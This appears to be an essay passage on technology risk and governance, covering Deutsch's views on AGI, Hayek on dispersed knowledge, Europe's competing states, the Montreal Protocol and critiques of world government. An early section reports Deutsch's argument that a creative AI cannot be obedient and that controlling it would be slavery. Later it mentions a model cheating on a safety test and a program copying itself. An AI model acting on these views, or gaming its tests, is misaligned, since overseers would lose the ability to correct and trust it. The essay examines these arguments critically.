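Climate policy has both problems. Deutsch told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that cutting carbon dioxide emissions should rank third, after geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and protecting people from the effects of climate change. Lea-Henry explains in *Climate Change and the Joys of Punishment* that Deutsch thinks it dangerous to avoid problems instead of solving them. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions keeps options open. However, money spent on a power plant that turns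 out to be unnecessary can't be recovered either.

### What Deutsch says about AI

Deutsch's view of AI depends on a sharp distinction between ordinary AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He considers ordinary AI, including ChatGPT, a useful tool. An AGI would be a program that could create new explanations, as people do, and he thinks it would *be* a person, with feelings and rights. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* even calls AI the opposite of AGI, and says that progress in one is not progress in the other. The April 2026 blog post *Quantum Physicist on the AI Bottleneck* attributes much the same view to him.

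In the dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch argued that a creative system cannot be obedient. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find new sources of electricity and had limited its thoughts to what seemed relevant, it would never have considered uranium. He thinks the same applies to limiting its values, because it must choose between lines of research and may need to revise its reasons for choosing. In his view, forcing such a mind to work for people would be slavery, and a slave revolt is the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe.

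Pinker replied that a machine could have unlimited knowledge and still pursue a goal as fixed as a thermostat's. Deutsch answered that a system with fixed goals would eventually reach a dead end. That may be true in the long run, but such a system could do a great deal of damage first. A program that helped someone design a virus would be dangerous even if it were not a person and had no feelings.

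Deutsch compared AGI safety research in 2023 to research on starship safety, because nobody knew what the technology would be. He considered ordinary AI safety a duller matter, like deciding how many fewer people driverless cars should kill than human drivers do. He also doubted that an AI could improve itself explosively, because better hardware requires experiments, which take time no matter how fast the AI is. This is a good point about hardware, but it applies less to software, which a program can rewrite and test much faster.

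Deutsch's remarks have influenced some people who used to fear AI. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, one of them, who had considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, credits him with changing their mind. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch defends the view that AGIs will be no more dangerous than human beings. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. In a population of eight billion, that would be about 80 people, more than enough to cause a catastrophe with the kind of cheap weapon Bostrom imagines. A dangerous program might also make a thousand copies of itself overnight, which a dangerous person cannot do.

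Deutsch wants some precautions for AGI. He told Pinker that when people are about to create it, they must change their laws, including those on education, so that the new minds do not become enemies of civilization. In late 2023 he saw no sign of AGI and guessed that it was a very long way off. But if nobody can predict discoveries, there may be too little warning to change the laws first.

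## Dispersed knowledge and competition between states

Deutsch's objection concerns knowledge that nobody has yet, whereas the economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that people already have but no government can collect. Hayek's followers conclude that a central planner would steer technology badly, and many would rather have several governments trying different rules than one set of rules for everybody.

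### Hayek on knowledge and competition

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular times and places. A shipper, for example, earns his living by finding tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent relies almost entirely on knowing about temporary opportunities. Such knowledge is soon out of date, and statistics omit it because they combine goods that differ in location and quality. Hayek was replying to the many economists of the 1940s who thought that a government with good enough statistics could run an economy.

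Markets use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Tens of thousands of people then use less tin, although hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated in 2002). He said it would be absurd to hold a contest if everyone knew the winner beforehand, and that competition is useful because it uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including people's own abilities. A worker could not list all her skills for a government agency, because many of them consist in noticing an opportunity once prices signal it.

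Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers useful facts, because an observer would have to know all those facts already. The only test is to compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and he thought history strongly supported his view. The economist Ulrich Witt is less sure. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) argues that if nobody can predict what rival innovators will produce, nobody can be certain that it will serve the common good.

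### What a regulator would have to know

Hayek conceded one point to planners, that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best available scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose the experts.

This concession matters a great deal for technology. Imagine an agency that must approve every use of an AI model before a hospital, farm or school adopts it. It would have to know that the nurses on one ward lose an hour a night to copying notes, and thousands of similar facts. Now imagine an agency that only tests whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It needs virologists and programmers, and can do its job without ever hearing of the ward. So the knowledge problem counts mainly against the first agency. (Choosing experts is still hard, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.)

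Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes a similar distinction. He assumes that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and asks where the risk lies and whether a proposed rule targets it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, cautions against even statutes aimed at a specific technological threat, which members of Congress propose by the hundred every year. It argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. This advice is sensible where general laws on fraud or negligence already cover the harm, but those laws mostly take effect after the damage is done.

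Prices also carry less information about danger than about the scarcity of a good such as tin. When a laboratory raises the risk of a pandemic, no price rises unless a law or an insurer makes the laboratory pay for the risk. Somebody on the spot may still know about a danger, such as an engineer who has watched a model cheat on a safety test. Hayek's argument gives regulators a good reason to make it easy for such people to tell them.

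### Whether advanced AI could replace the market

Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future in *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper. They consider whether a sufficiently capable AI could solve the knowledge problem, since it could process far more information than any ministry. They distinguish *aggregating* information, which means combining what people have revealed, from *eliciting* it, which means getting people to reveal it. They accept that computers have made aggregation without markets easier, and that AI could improve it further.

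They doubt that AI could take over the job of eliciting what people know, because much of that knowledge is tacit and people cannot simply report it. Somebody choosing a flat may not know how much rent a shorter commute is worth to her until she compares two real flats at real prices. On the stronger view in Hayek's 1968 lecture, there was no fact about what it was worth to her until she chose, so an AI would have had nothing to collect.

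An AI that watched people closely enough could probably guess many of their choices, as online shops already try to do. But its guesses would rely on records of choices people made freely, and the watching would be uncomfortably close to Bostrom's surveillance system.

Goldstein and Salib add that even a planner with perfect information could not change the outcome of a perfectly working market to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. So for them the important question is when markets fail. They are not very worried about externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. They argue that harmful externalities are usually local, as when a car crash injures people nearby, and that AI could make them easier to measure and tax. They say an externality almost never affects everyone everywhere. That may be true, but risk-minimizers are worried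 about global catastrophes, which would be an exception.

Their argument is more damaging to the long reflection. At 3 percent growth, the world economy would be roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for radical change would therefore have to prevent even modest growth. If the reflection is instead just what free societies have been doing for centuries, Goldstein and Salib are unsure what its supporters want to add. The dilemma weakens if the reflection forbids only a few irreversible steps. A ban on settling other stars would leave most of the economy free to grow, at least for a long while.

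### Rival states in Europe, one empire in China

Hayek's test calls for a historical comparison, usually between Europe and China. After the western Roman Empire fell, nobody united Europe again for long. China also broke up after the Han dynasty, but the Sui reunited it in the sixth century, and later dynasties repeatedly restored the empire. The economic historian Eric Jones called the European arrangement the "states system". In *The European Miracle* (1981) he argued that rulers had to restrain themselves because merchants and craftsmen could leave for a rival state. Such rivalry between governments with different rules is called jurisdictional competition, and it lets people compare results and move.

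Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, applies the idea to thinkers. In a column for VoxEU, he writes that rulers competed for the best intellectuals and artisans, and that a ruler who suppressed original thought would lose his cleverest subjects to other states. Smugglers also took Galileo's banned works out of Italy, and publishers in Protestant cities printed them, in Strasbourg in 1635 and Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. Mokyr's *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development* uses a sample of creative people to measure their mobility, which made it hard for any single ruler to control them.

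Columbus is a good example of competition as discovery. The king of Portugal turned him down because his advisers thought Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. They were right about the distance, but neither they nor Columbus knew a continent was in the way. He found another sponsor in Spain. If a single government had ruled Europe and taken the same expert advice, he would have stayed at home, at least for a time. The people of the Americas, who had no say in the voyage, suffered terribly as a result of it.

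The historian Walter Scheidel makes the boldest version of the case in *Escape from Rome* (2019). In Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019), he explains that empires brought peace and stability but tended to stifle experiment and dissent by preserving the status quo. Koyama's review of the book, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), discusses Scheidel's example of a monopoly on decisions, the Chinese fleet of the early fifteenth century. The Ming court sent out huge, costly expeditions, then stopped them when its politics changed. The Qing dynasty later persecuted writers through "literary inquisitions", and the scholars it targeted had no neighbouring Chinese state to flee to.

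### What historians dispute

Political division alone cannot be enough. India and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, but none of them industrialized first. Mokyr answers that Europe combined many governments with a single market for ideas. Scholars shared Latin, while printing and better postal services carried their arguments across borders. A large market also mattered to inventors. Matthew Boulton told James Watt in 1769 that Watt's steam engine was not worth making for three counties, but was well worth making for the whole world.

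In *The Great Escape*, Turchin (2020) argues that the contrast between Europe and China is real but less stark than most accounts suggest. China's long periods of division mostly support Scheidel's thesis. The Warring States period produced Confucianism and Taoism, and gunpowder weapons developed fastest when China had several governments. But Turchin points out that Southeast Asia and southern India, like Europe, were not repeatedly united under large empires. The historian Tonio Andrade adds that China was often divided and at war before 1683, so constant military competition was not unique to Europe.

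Kenneth Pomeranz instead emphasizes the land and raw materials that Europeans took from their colonies. Scheidel replies that rivalry drove them overseas in the first place. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) praises Scheidel's scholarship but calls his argument unconvincing, and mentions the rise of agrarian capitalism as one alternative. Koyama finds the emphasis on political division fairly persuasive but concedes that nobody can yet say how much the division mattered.

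*Unified China and Divided Europe*, a paper by Ko, Koyama and Sng, argues that central rule gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more exposed to occasional large losses of population. War was more common in Europe, yet the most destructive wars before modern times were Chinese. This counts against assuming that a single authority is safer, but the evidence predates modern weapons. Europe's rivalries later led to two world wars, and the superpower rivalry that followed produced large nuclear arsenals.

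This history is also hard to apply to technology that can harm people in other countries, because publishing Galileo in Leiden made nobody in Rome less safe. The Inquisition would have disagreed, because it believed that heresy endangered souls wherever it spread. Censors can always claim that a danger crosses borders, so a government that wants other countries to adopt its ban should have to show how the harm would reach its own country.

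### Regulators who copy one another

Moving abroad helps an innovator only if the rules there are different. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they usually aren't. His 2020 blog post *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias, responded to a book that blamed American regulation for killing nuclear power and holding back aviation. Hanson asked why dozens of other countries had not seized the chance to get ahead.

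The great powers' worries about weapons might explain the pattern in nuclear power, but Hanson sees it elsewhere too. Most of the world copied American rules for aircraft and for allocating radio frequencies. People had expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not. Early in 2020, health authorities around the world planned to treat COVID-19 like other recent viruses, then switched to lockdowns and masks at about the same time. Hanson says governments everywhere rejected alternatives such as variolation (deliberately infecting people with a small dose of the virus) and challenge trials (exposing volunteers to the virus to test a vaccine).

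Hanson's explanation is that elites in all countries talk to one another, reach a consensus and press regulators to follow it. He compares this to a band of foragers who settle a problem by gossip. Regulators who depart from the consensus and fail get far more blame than those who fail with everyone else. Policy therefore varies more over time than between places, which leaves few policy differences to compare. He credits John Nye with a second explanation, that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, and latecomers hesitate to defy the standards those countries have set.

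Hanson chose his examples to make a point and did not count the many cases in which countries differed. Italy closed its last reactors after a referendum in 1987, while France came to rely on nuclear power for most of its electricity. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in the spring of 2020. British researchers ran a COVID-19 challenge trial in 2021. Rwanda let an American company, Zipline, deliver blood by drone in 2016, years before the company could offer a comparable service in the United States. Other countries can learn a lot from one that acts differently. Still, Hanson is right that nearly 200 governments will not necessarily try anything close to 200 different policies.

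Regulators may also converge on similar rules because they learn the same lessons from the same crashes, as one commenter on the post suggested. Another asked what pressure keeps them from regulating too much, which is the question Hanson's theory answers best.

Hanson gave a longer answer in June 2026, in another post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that firms adapt faster than governments because firms that find better methods replace those that don't. Normally, he says, one would want the faster system to guide the slower one, but governments direct markets and treat most market influence on government as corruption. He traces this to war, and sees excess regulation as a side effect of institutions that evolved for fighting. War favoured large states that could tax and conscript. Those states then merged local cultures into national ones to win support for their wars, and people who felt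 part of one nation became keener to regulate each other.

However, if firms could also shape the rules, many would find it cheaper to change a safety rule than to obey it. Hanson himself notes that courts settle disputes well partly because the disputants cannot influence them too much. The same reasoning supports keeping safety inspectors independent of the companies they inspect.

### Ten states and a shared risk

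Suppose ten states can each gain 10 by permitting a risky activity. Each state that permits it adds an expected loss of 50, split equally among all ten, so each loses 5. A state that permits the activity therefore gains a net 5 from doing so, whatever the others do.

| Other states that permit it | Result for a state that forbids it | Result for a state that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +5 |
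| 4 | −20 | −15 |
| 9 | −45 | −40 |

A state is always 5 better off permitting the activity, so all ten permit it and each ends at 10 − 50 = −40. If all ten had forbidden it, each would have ended at zero. Jurisdictional competition makes this worse, because a state that forbids the activity loses business to its neighbours and still bears nearly all of the risk. Seeing these results gives no state a reason to change its policy.

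A larger state that bore more than a fifth of the loss would forbid the activity out of self-interest, since its share would exceed the gain of 10. If the activity might kill everyone, even a small state might have more to lose than to gain.

But self-interest protects the world only if every state judges the danger correctly. If each of the ten has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding that the activity is safe, the chance that at least one permits it is about 65 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016, and recommended that people facing it give some weight to what the others have decided. The conformity Hanson dislikes therefore has some value when a single mistake could harm everyone, though it will also stop a lone dissenter who is right.

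An agreement to forbid the activity would leave each state 40 better off, but it would need enforcement. If nine states comply and one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the others lose 5 each. A trade penalty of more than 5 would remove the temptation, and imposing it would not require a world government. The agreement would also need reasonably accurate estimates. If the activity were worth 60 to each state instead of 10, forbidding it everywhere would leave each state 10 worse off.

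### One limit and many methods

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying polycentric systems, which fall between a single authority and a free-for-all. They have many centres of decision, at different scales, each with some independence. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that small ones patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones. But crime laboratories worked better when several departments shared them, so the right scale depended on the task.

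Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishing rota at Alanya that Postrel admires and the conditions such arrangements need, including clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small and increase. Fishers can see who is in the wrong place, and a cheat does little harm before being stopped. People endangered by a laboratory in another country may be unable to observe it, and a small first penalty is no use if the first offence is fatal. Polycentric governance suits the many uses of AI, and American states are already trying different laws, though some federal politicians want to override them. But at least one rule has to apply everywhere if any one place can endanger all the others.

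The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty of this kind. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, before researchers had fully established what caused the hole. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, like the trade penalty in the ten-state example. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

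The treaty left the methods to governments and firms. It weighted each CFC by the damage it does to ozone and limited the total, so a country could start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up. The United States taxed the chemicals and let companies trade their allowances. Electronics firms, which had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, switched to solvents made from citrus peel or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The negotiators didn't have to know any of this in advance. The limit made CFCs scarce, and their users responded much as the tin users do in Hayek's example.

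A mistake in a worldwide limit applies everywhere, so the treaty requires a scientific review at least every four years and lets the parties tighten controls without negotiating a new treaty. They first agreed to halve CFCs, and by 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those too. There was also cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the cheating was exposed.

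AI would be harder to control by treaty than CFCs were. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly enough for governments to correct their first limit, and air samples taken thousands of miles away revealed cheating. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support controls as it developed substitutes. A treaty on AI would need a measure as informative as tons of CFCs, and the usual candidate is the computing power used to train a model. But a ton of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, while AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power.

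## Warnings against world government from Robin Hanson and Peter Thiel

Treaties such as the Montreal Protocol bind states without replacing them, but Robin Hanson and Peter Thiel think fear of catastrophe could produce a world government that nobody could leave or remove. Thiel, an American investor, co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He argues partly from the Bible and Hanson mostly from economics, but their conclusions overlap a good deal.

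### Why the long reflection would need a world government

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacks the long reflection, whose supporters want to delay irreversible steps such as settling other stars. He replies that ordinary change is often irreversible too. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades the results are so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive. For example, households bought cars one at a time, builders put up suburbs for drivers, and shops followed. Restoring the old cities now would mean rehousing millions of people.

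Preventing all such changes for centuries would mean controlling many everyday decisions in every country. Hanson says this would take global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than that needed to prevent a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. He thinks it would deserve to be called world government.

He also fears that the regime would never end, because people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change. Suppose ten groups each have a veto and an independent 80 percent chance of voting to end the regime. All ten would agree only about 11 percent of the time, but with a fresh vote every 25 years, the regime would still have about a 60 percent chance of ending within two centuries. If habit lowered each group's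 chance to 50 percent, a vote would succeed only about once in a thousand tries. So the veto is dangerous mainly because attitudes would change under the regime, as Hanson expects.

One defender replies that people lived in fairly static societies for most of history, so a long reflection would suit them better than Hanson supposes. That may be true, but it would also make them more likely never to end the reflection. Another defender would prefer even a dystopian reflection to an AI that destroyed humanity. However, the reflection is supposed to begin after humanity has brought such risks under control, so it cannot be how humanity controls them.

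Hanson allows that the world might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to give people longer to consider especially important decisions, so he concedes that targeted restraint differs from general restraint. His argument is strong against halting change across society while philosophers deliberate, but it gives no reason to oppose a rule for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

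### Voluntary forms of reflection

Supporters of the long reflection have said little about how anyone would enforce it. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute listed implementation only as a question, according to MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Ord's version is fairly relaxed. In *The Precipice* he expects the pursuit of knowledge, prosperity and justice to continue alongside the reflection, and many people to take only a passing interest in it. In a later passage, quoted in the online discussion thread *peterbarnett's shortform*, MacAskill describes a related idea, "viatopia", a waystation from which humanity could go on to many good futures. He compares it to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before she knows what she wants to do.

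Goldstein and Salib argue that the long reflection is liberal only in the abstract. Its supporters praise open debate, but free people also trade, invent things and found new communities, and any of these can change a society's values before the debate is over. Ord's relaxed version avoids this objection by allowing these activities, but the world may then have changed beyond recognition by the time anyone reaches a conclusion.

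A voluntary reflection also could not stop a single group from launching a ship to another star while everyone else was still deliberating, so even a mild version needs some enforcement. A ban on a few named steps would be much easier to enforce than a ban on irreversible change in general, since inspectors could watch launch sites without monitoring households.

### Hanson's reply to the vulnerable world hypothesis

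Hanson had already answered Bostrom's case for global governance in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018). He admires Bostrom but complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance and passes quickly over the drawbacks because they are well known. Hanson says anyone who imagines new reasons for strong government in the far future should put as much effort into imagining new ways it could go wrong.

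He also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people in the technology industry say they are, citing guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but he had not seen a data series that showed the trend for any of these. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One case consistent with his view is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained chemists and a great deal of money but killed fewer than 20 people in its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

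The lack of a trend is somewhat reassuring about existing weapons, but a black ball would be a sudden break from the past. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of bomb damage up to 1944. A commenter on the post pointed out that cost per death can also mislead, because someone who steals a bomb doesn't have to pay what it cost to build.

Hanson's other worry is that extreme cases make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that would justify more government against an unlikely disaster that more government would cause. He would rather improve governance first, so that people could have more of its benefits with fewer of its harms, and this is sensible if there is time to do it.

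### A government that rots, or one that works

Hanson has long expected that a world government will eventually form, partly because people are so eager to decide their future together. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he warns that it might rot, as he thinks organizations and legal systems tend to do, with no competitor to replace it. It might also lead civilization into a kind of suicide, or forbid the settlement of space because colonists could escape its control.

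Hanson did not consider these immediate concerns. Existing forms of government get less competent and less accountable as they grow, and he thinks a world government built on them would probably not last long. But he invented futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them, and he hopes it will work far better than present governments. If it does, a world government might last. A futarchy with the goals of lasting as long as possible and pleasing its residents could be very good at preventing rivals, and humanity might live comfortably under it while shrinking towards extinction.

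*Dangers of Competent Governance* explains why. Weak government may be a large part of why the world has had so much competition, which weeds out customs that don't work. If many countries adopted stronger government, some would use it for bad ends and decline faster, while others would flourish. Hanson thinks this variety would be painful at first but healthy in the long run, whereas a single world government would leave no others to flourish if it declined.

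### Caplan on totalitarianism without rivals

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, makes a more historical argument. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković asked him to write a chapter on totalitarianism for their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and he summarized it on the economics website Econlib (2005).

Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, China moved towards a market economy after Mao, and Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. He explains this by arguing that such regimes depend on each new leader believing in the system, which rival states make difficult. If a totalitarian state shuts out the world, it falls dangerously far behind its neighbours, but if it stays in touch, its future leaders see that people live better elsewhere, and some of them lose faith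 in the system.

A world state could stagnate safely because there would be no other countries to fall behind. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help it, because officials find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threaten them. He concludes that movement towards world government is the great political danger. In the chapter, he guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5 percent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one.

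North Korea shows that rival states are not always enough to end a tyranny. Its people have had a far richer neighbour for decades, yet power has passed twice within the ruling family. Foreign enemies can also help a dictator by giving him an excuse for emergency powers. Still, outside armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and people can flee a national tyranny to another country.

### Tabarrok on the risks a world state would add

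The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects to a global surveillance state on the risk-minimizer's own terms. He argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that, its other drawbacks aside, such a state would probably *increase* existential risk.

States carried out the deliberate killings that came closest in scale to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 percent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. Tabarrok says a government charged with preventing every disaster would first have to stay in power, which would give it reason to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress harmless inventions that might create a rival elite. Groups with narrower aims would also compete to take control of it. He notes that present governments do not even use the powers they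 have for the common good, since many subsidize fossil fuels.

He adds that the state would need some of the technologies it was supposed to contain. Bostrom's surveillance system relies on AI, and his imagined global authority keeps nuclear weapons in case a country tries to break away. A civil war inside a world state could be as deadly as a war between states.

Tabarrok's own remedy is wide and fast progress. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote, and reasons that people who draw many balls at once are more likely to have the antidote in time. This helps, but the effect can be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out in an earlier batch than the antidote about 45 percent of the time. Looking for the antidote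 first would help far more, though Tabarrok doubts that governments can reliably identify it.

A reader of the essay objected that Bostrom claims less than Tabarrok suggests. Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for certain "black balls" (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them), and says the strength of the case for it is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Tabarrok doesn't estimate that probability, so he makes the added risk plausible but doesn't show that it outweighs the risk removed.

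Caplan's guess allows a rough version of this comparison. Suppose a world state has a 25 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. If the state eliminated the risk of catastrophe, it would be worth having only if that risk had been above 25 percent. If it eliminated half the risk, the risk would have to have been above 50 percent. Ord's estimate of one in six is below both figures, though it covers a single century and Caplan's guess covers a much longer period. Any narrower measure that reduced the risk beforehand would make a world state harder to justify, because there would be less risk left for it to remove.

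### Thiel's argument without its theology

Thiel set out his version in a two-part interview with the Hoover Institution in October 2024. Without the theology, his argument is roughly that people have known since 1945 that weapons could destroy civilization, and have repeatedly been told that only global authority can save them. These warnings range from the 1946 film "One World or None" to Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Few people would want a worldwide surveillance state for its own sake, but frightened people might accept one. Nobody could then leave, and Thiel expects high taxes and unchecked power, "like East Germany with no escape". He says stopping dangerous AI would mean monitoring every keystroke everywhere.

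He concludes that people should worry more about world government than about catastrophe, because hardly anyone worries about it now. Neglect can be a reason to pay more attention to a danger, but it can also mean the danger is remote, and the history since 1946 suggests that world government was. That year the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Both countries then spent four decades in fear of nuclear war without giving up their sovereignty.

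Thiel also claims that stopping growth is even riskier than dangerous technology. He argues that without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people become nastier and politics more autocratic. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates his case in secular terms. It adds the premise that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future, and concludes that people should accept more risk from new technologies.

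The link between stagnation and tyranny is plausible but loose. The collapse of German output in the Depression helped bring Hitler to power, but Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and has stayed peaceful and democratic. The premise that growth depends on AI matters more, because without it, limiting AI would not stop growth. That premise looks too strong, since recent advances such as solar power and messenger-RNA vaccines did not depend on frontier AI.

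### What the theology adds

In four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, Thiel described the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who want world government in order to stop science. This is unfair to Bostrom, who regards permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

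*The Pope and the Antichrist*, Thiel's July 2026 essay with Wolfe, is more about the Church. They regret that Pope Benedict XVI did not teach the young about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the biblical apocalypse, and ask how people can recover faith in the future. According to VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times*, the essay's main thesis is that Benedict believed he was living in the end times.

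Thiel says the religious language helps because "Antichrist or Armageddon" is a choice between two evils, which makes people look for a third way, whereas "one world or none" pushes them towards world government. That is a fair point about slogans, though people can reject a false choice without religious language. The theology also gives him a picture of how tyranny might arrive. In a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the Antichrist is an admired humanitarian who promises peace. This is a useful warning to people who expect a tyrant to be openly brutal.

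But the same view makes good intentions look suspicious. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that nobody can discuss the design of a carbon price in good faith with people who think it serves the Antichrist. Thiel's theology also leaves unclear whom to trust with power, because he sees the United States both as the natural candidate for the *katechon*, a force that holds the Antichrist back, and as the place where a one-world state might begin. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025) rejects the search for a political restrainer and replies to Thiel that the idea belongs to archaic religion rather than to Christianity.

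Lichtenberg also points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. Thiel has backed many AI companies, and Palantir sells surveillance software to governments. These interests are a good reason to check his factual claims, but they don't affect whether a world state would be dangerous. They also conflict, since Palantir could profit from a surveillance state, which would presumably need to buy software.

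### Assadi on a future that nobody chooses

Hanson and Caplan count on competition to keep governments tolerable. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, warns that competition can also produce a world almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. In future, digital minds competing for work might gradually lose any traits that did not make them more productive, perhaps even consciousness.

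Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an unchosen future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could agree among themselves to avoid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as some Andaman islanders did while the sea protected them. If at least one of these conditions is needed, the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three fail. For instance, if the chances of failure are 70, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier conditions have failed, the chance that all three fail is 21 percent. To get it below 1 percent, someone would have to be nearly 80 percent confident in each condition.

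This is a good reply to anyone who thinks avoiding world government is enough to keep the future free. Hanson is less troubled by it. In an online discussion, he said he would prefer an unconstrained economy of copied minds to a long reflection that never ended. Assadi does not recommend a world government. He quotes Caplan on the danger of tyranny and thinks agreements between states may be more promising.

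### Measures that need no world state

Hanson exempts limited restraints from his warning, and Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains. Thiel's position on limited agreements is less clear. In 2024 he said that countries should negotiate trade treaties but send negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because they will fight for better terms. The same approach could improve a safety treaty, since a negotiator who feared world government would insist on an end date and a right to leave. But in 2025 Thiel described existing tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system".

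In July 2026 Thiel also objected to Pope Leo XIV's calls to regulate AI, saying they would slow the United States and help China, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. This argument differs from his warning about world government because it applies even to a purely American law, which could hardly create a world state. The obvious response is an agreement that also binds China. Someone who opposes national rules because rivals won't follow them, and international rules because they lead to tyranny, has ruled out nearly every restriction without considering how dangerous the technology is.

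Small measures could still grow into a world government by degrees. Assadi suggests a useful place to draw the line, which is the point at which a global body can use force against states that defy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is well short of that. It helps countries to get civilian nuclear power and withholds the help from those it believes are building bombs. States could also put large deposits in escrow and forfeit them if they broke an agreement, as some researchers have proposed for climate treaties. (Whether a pause in AI training would need harsher enforcement depends on how easily inspectors can find the computers.)

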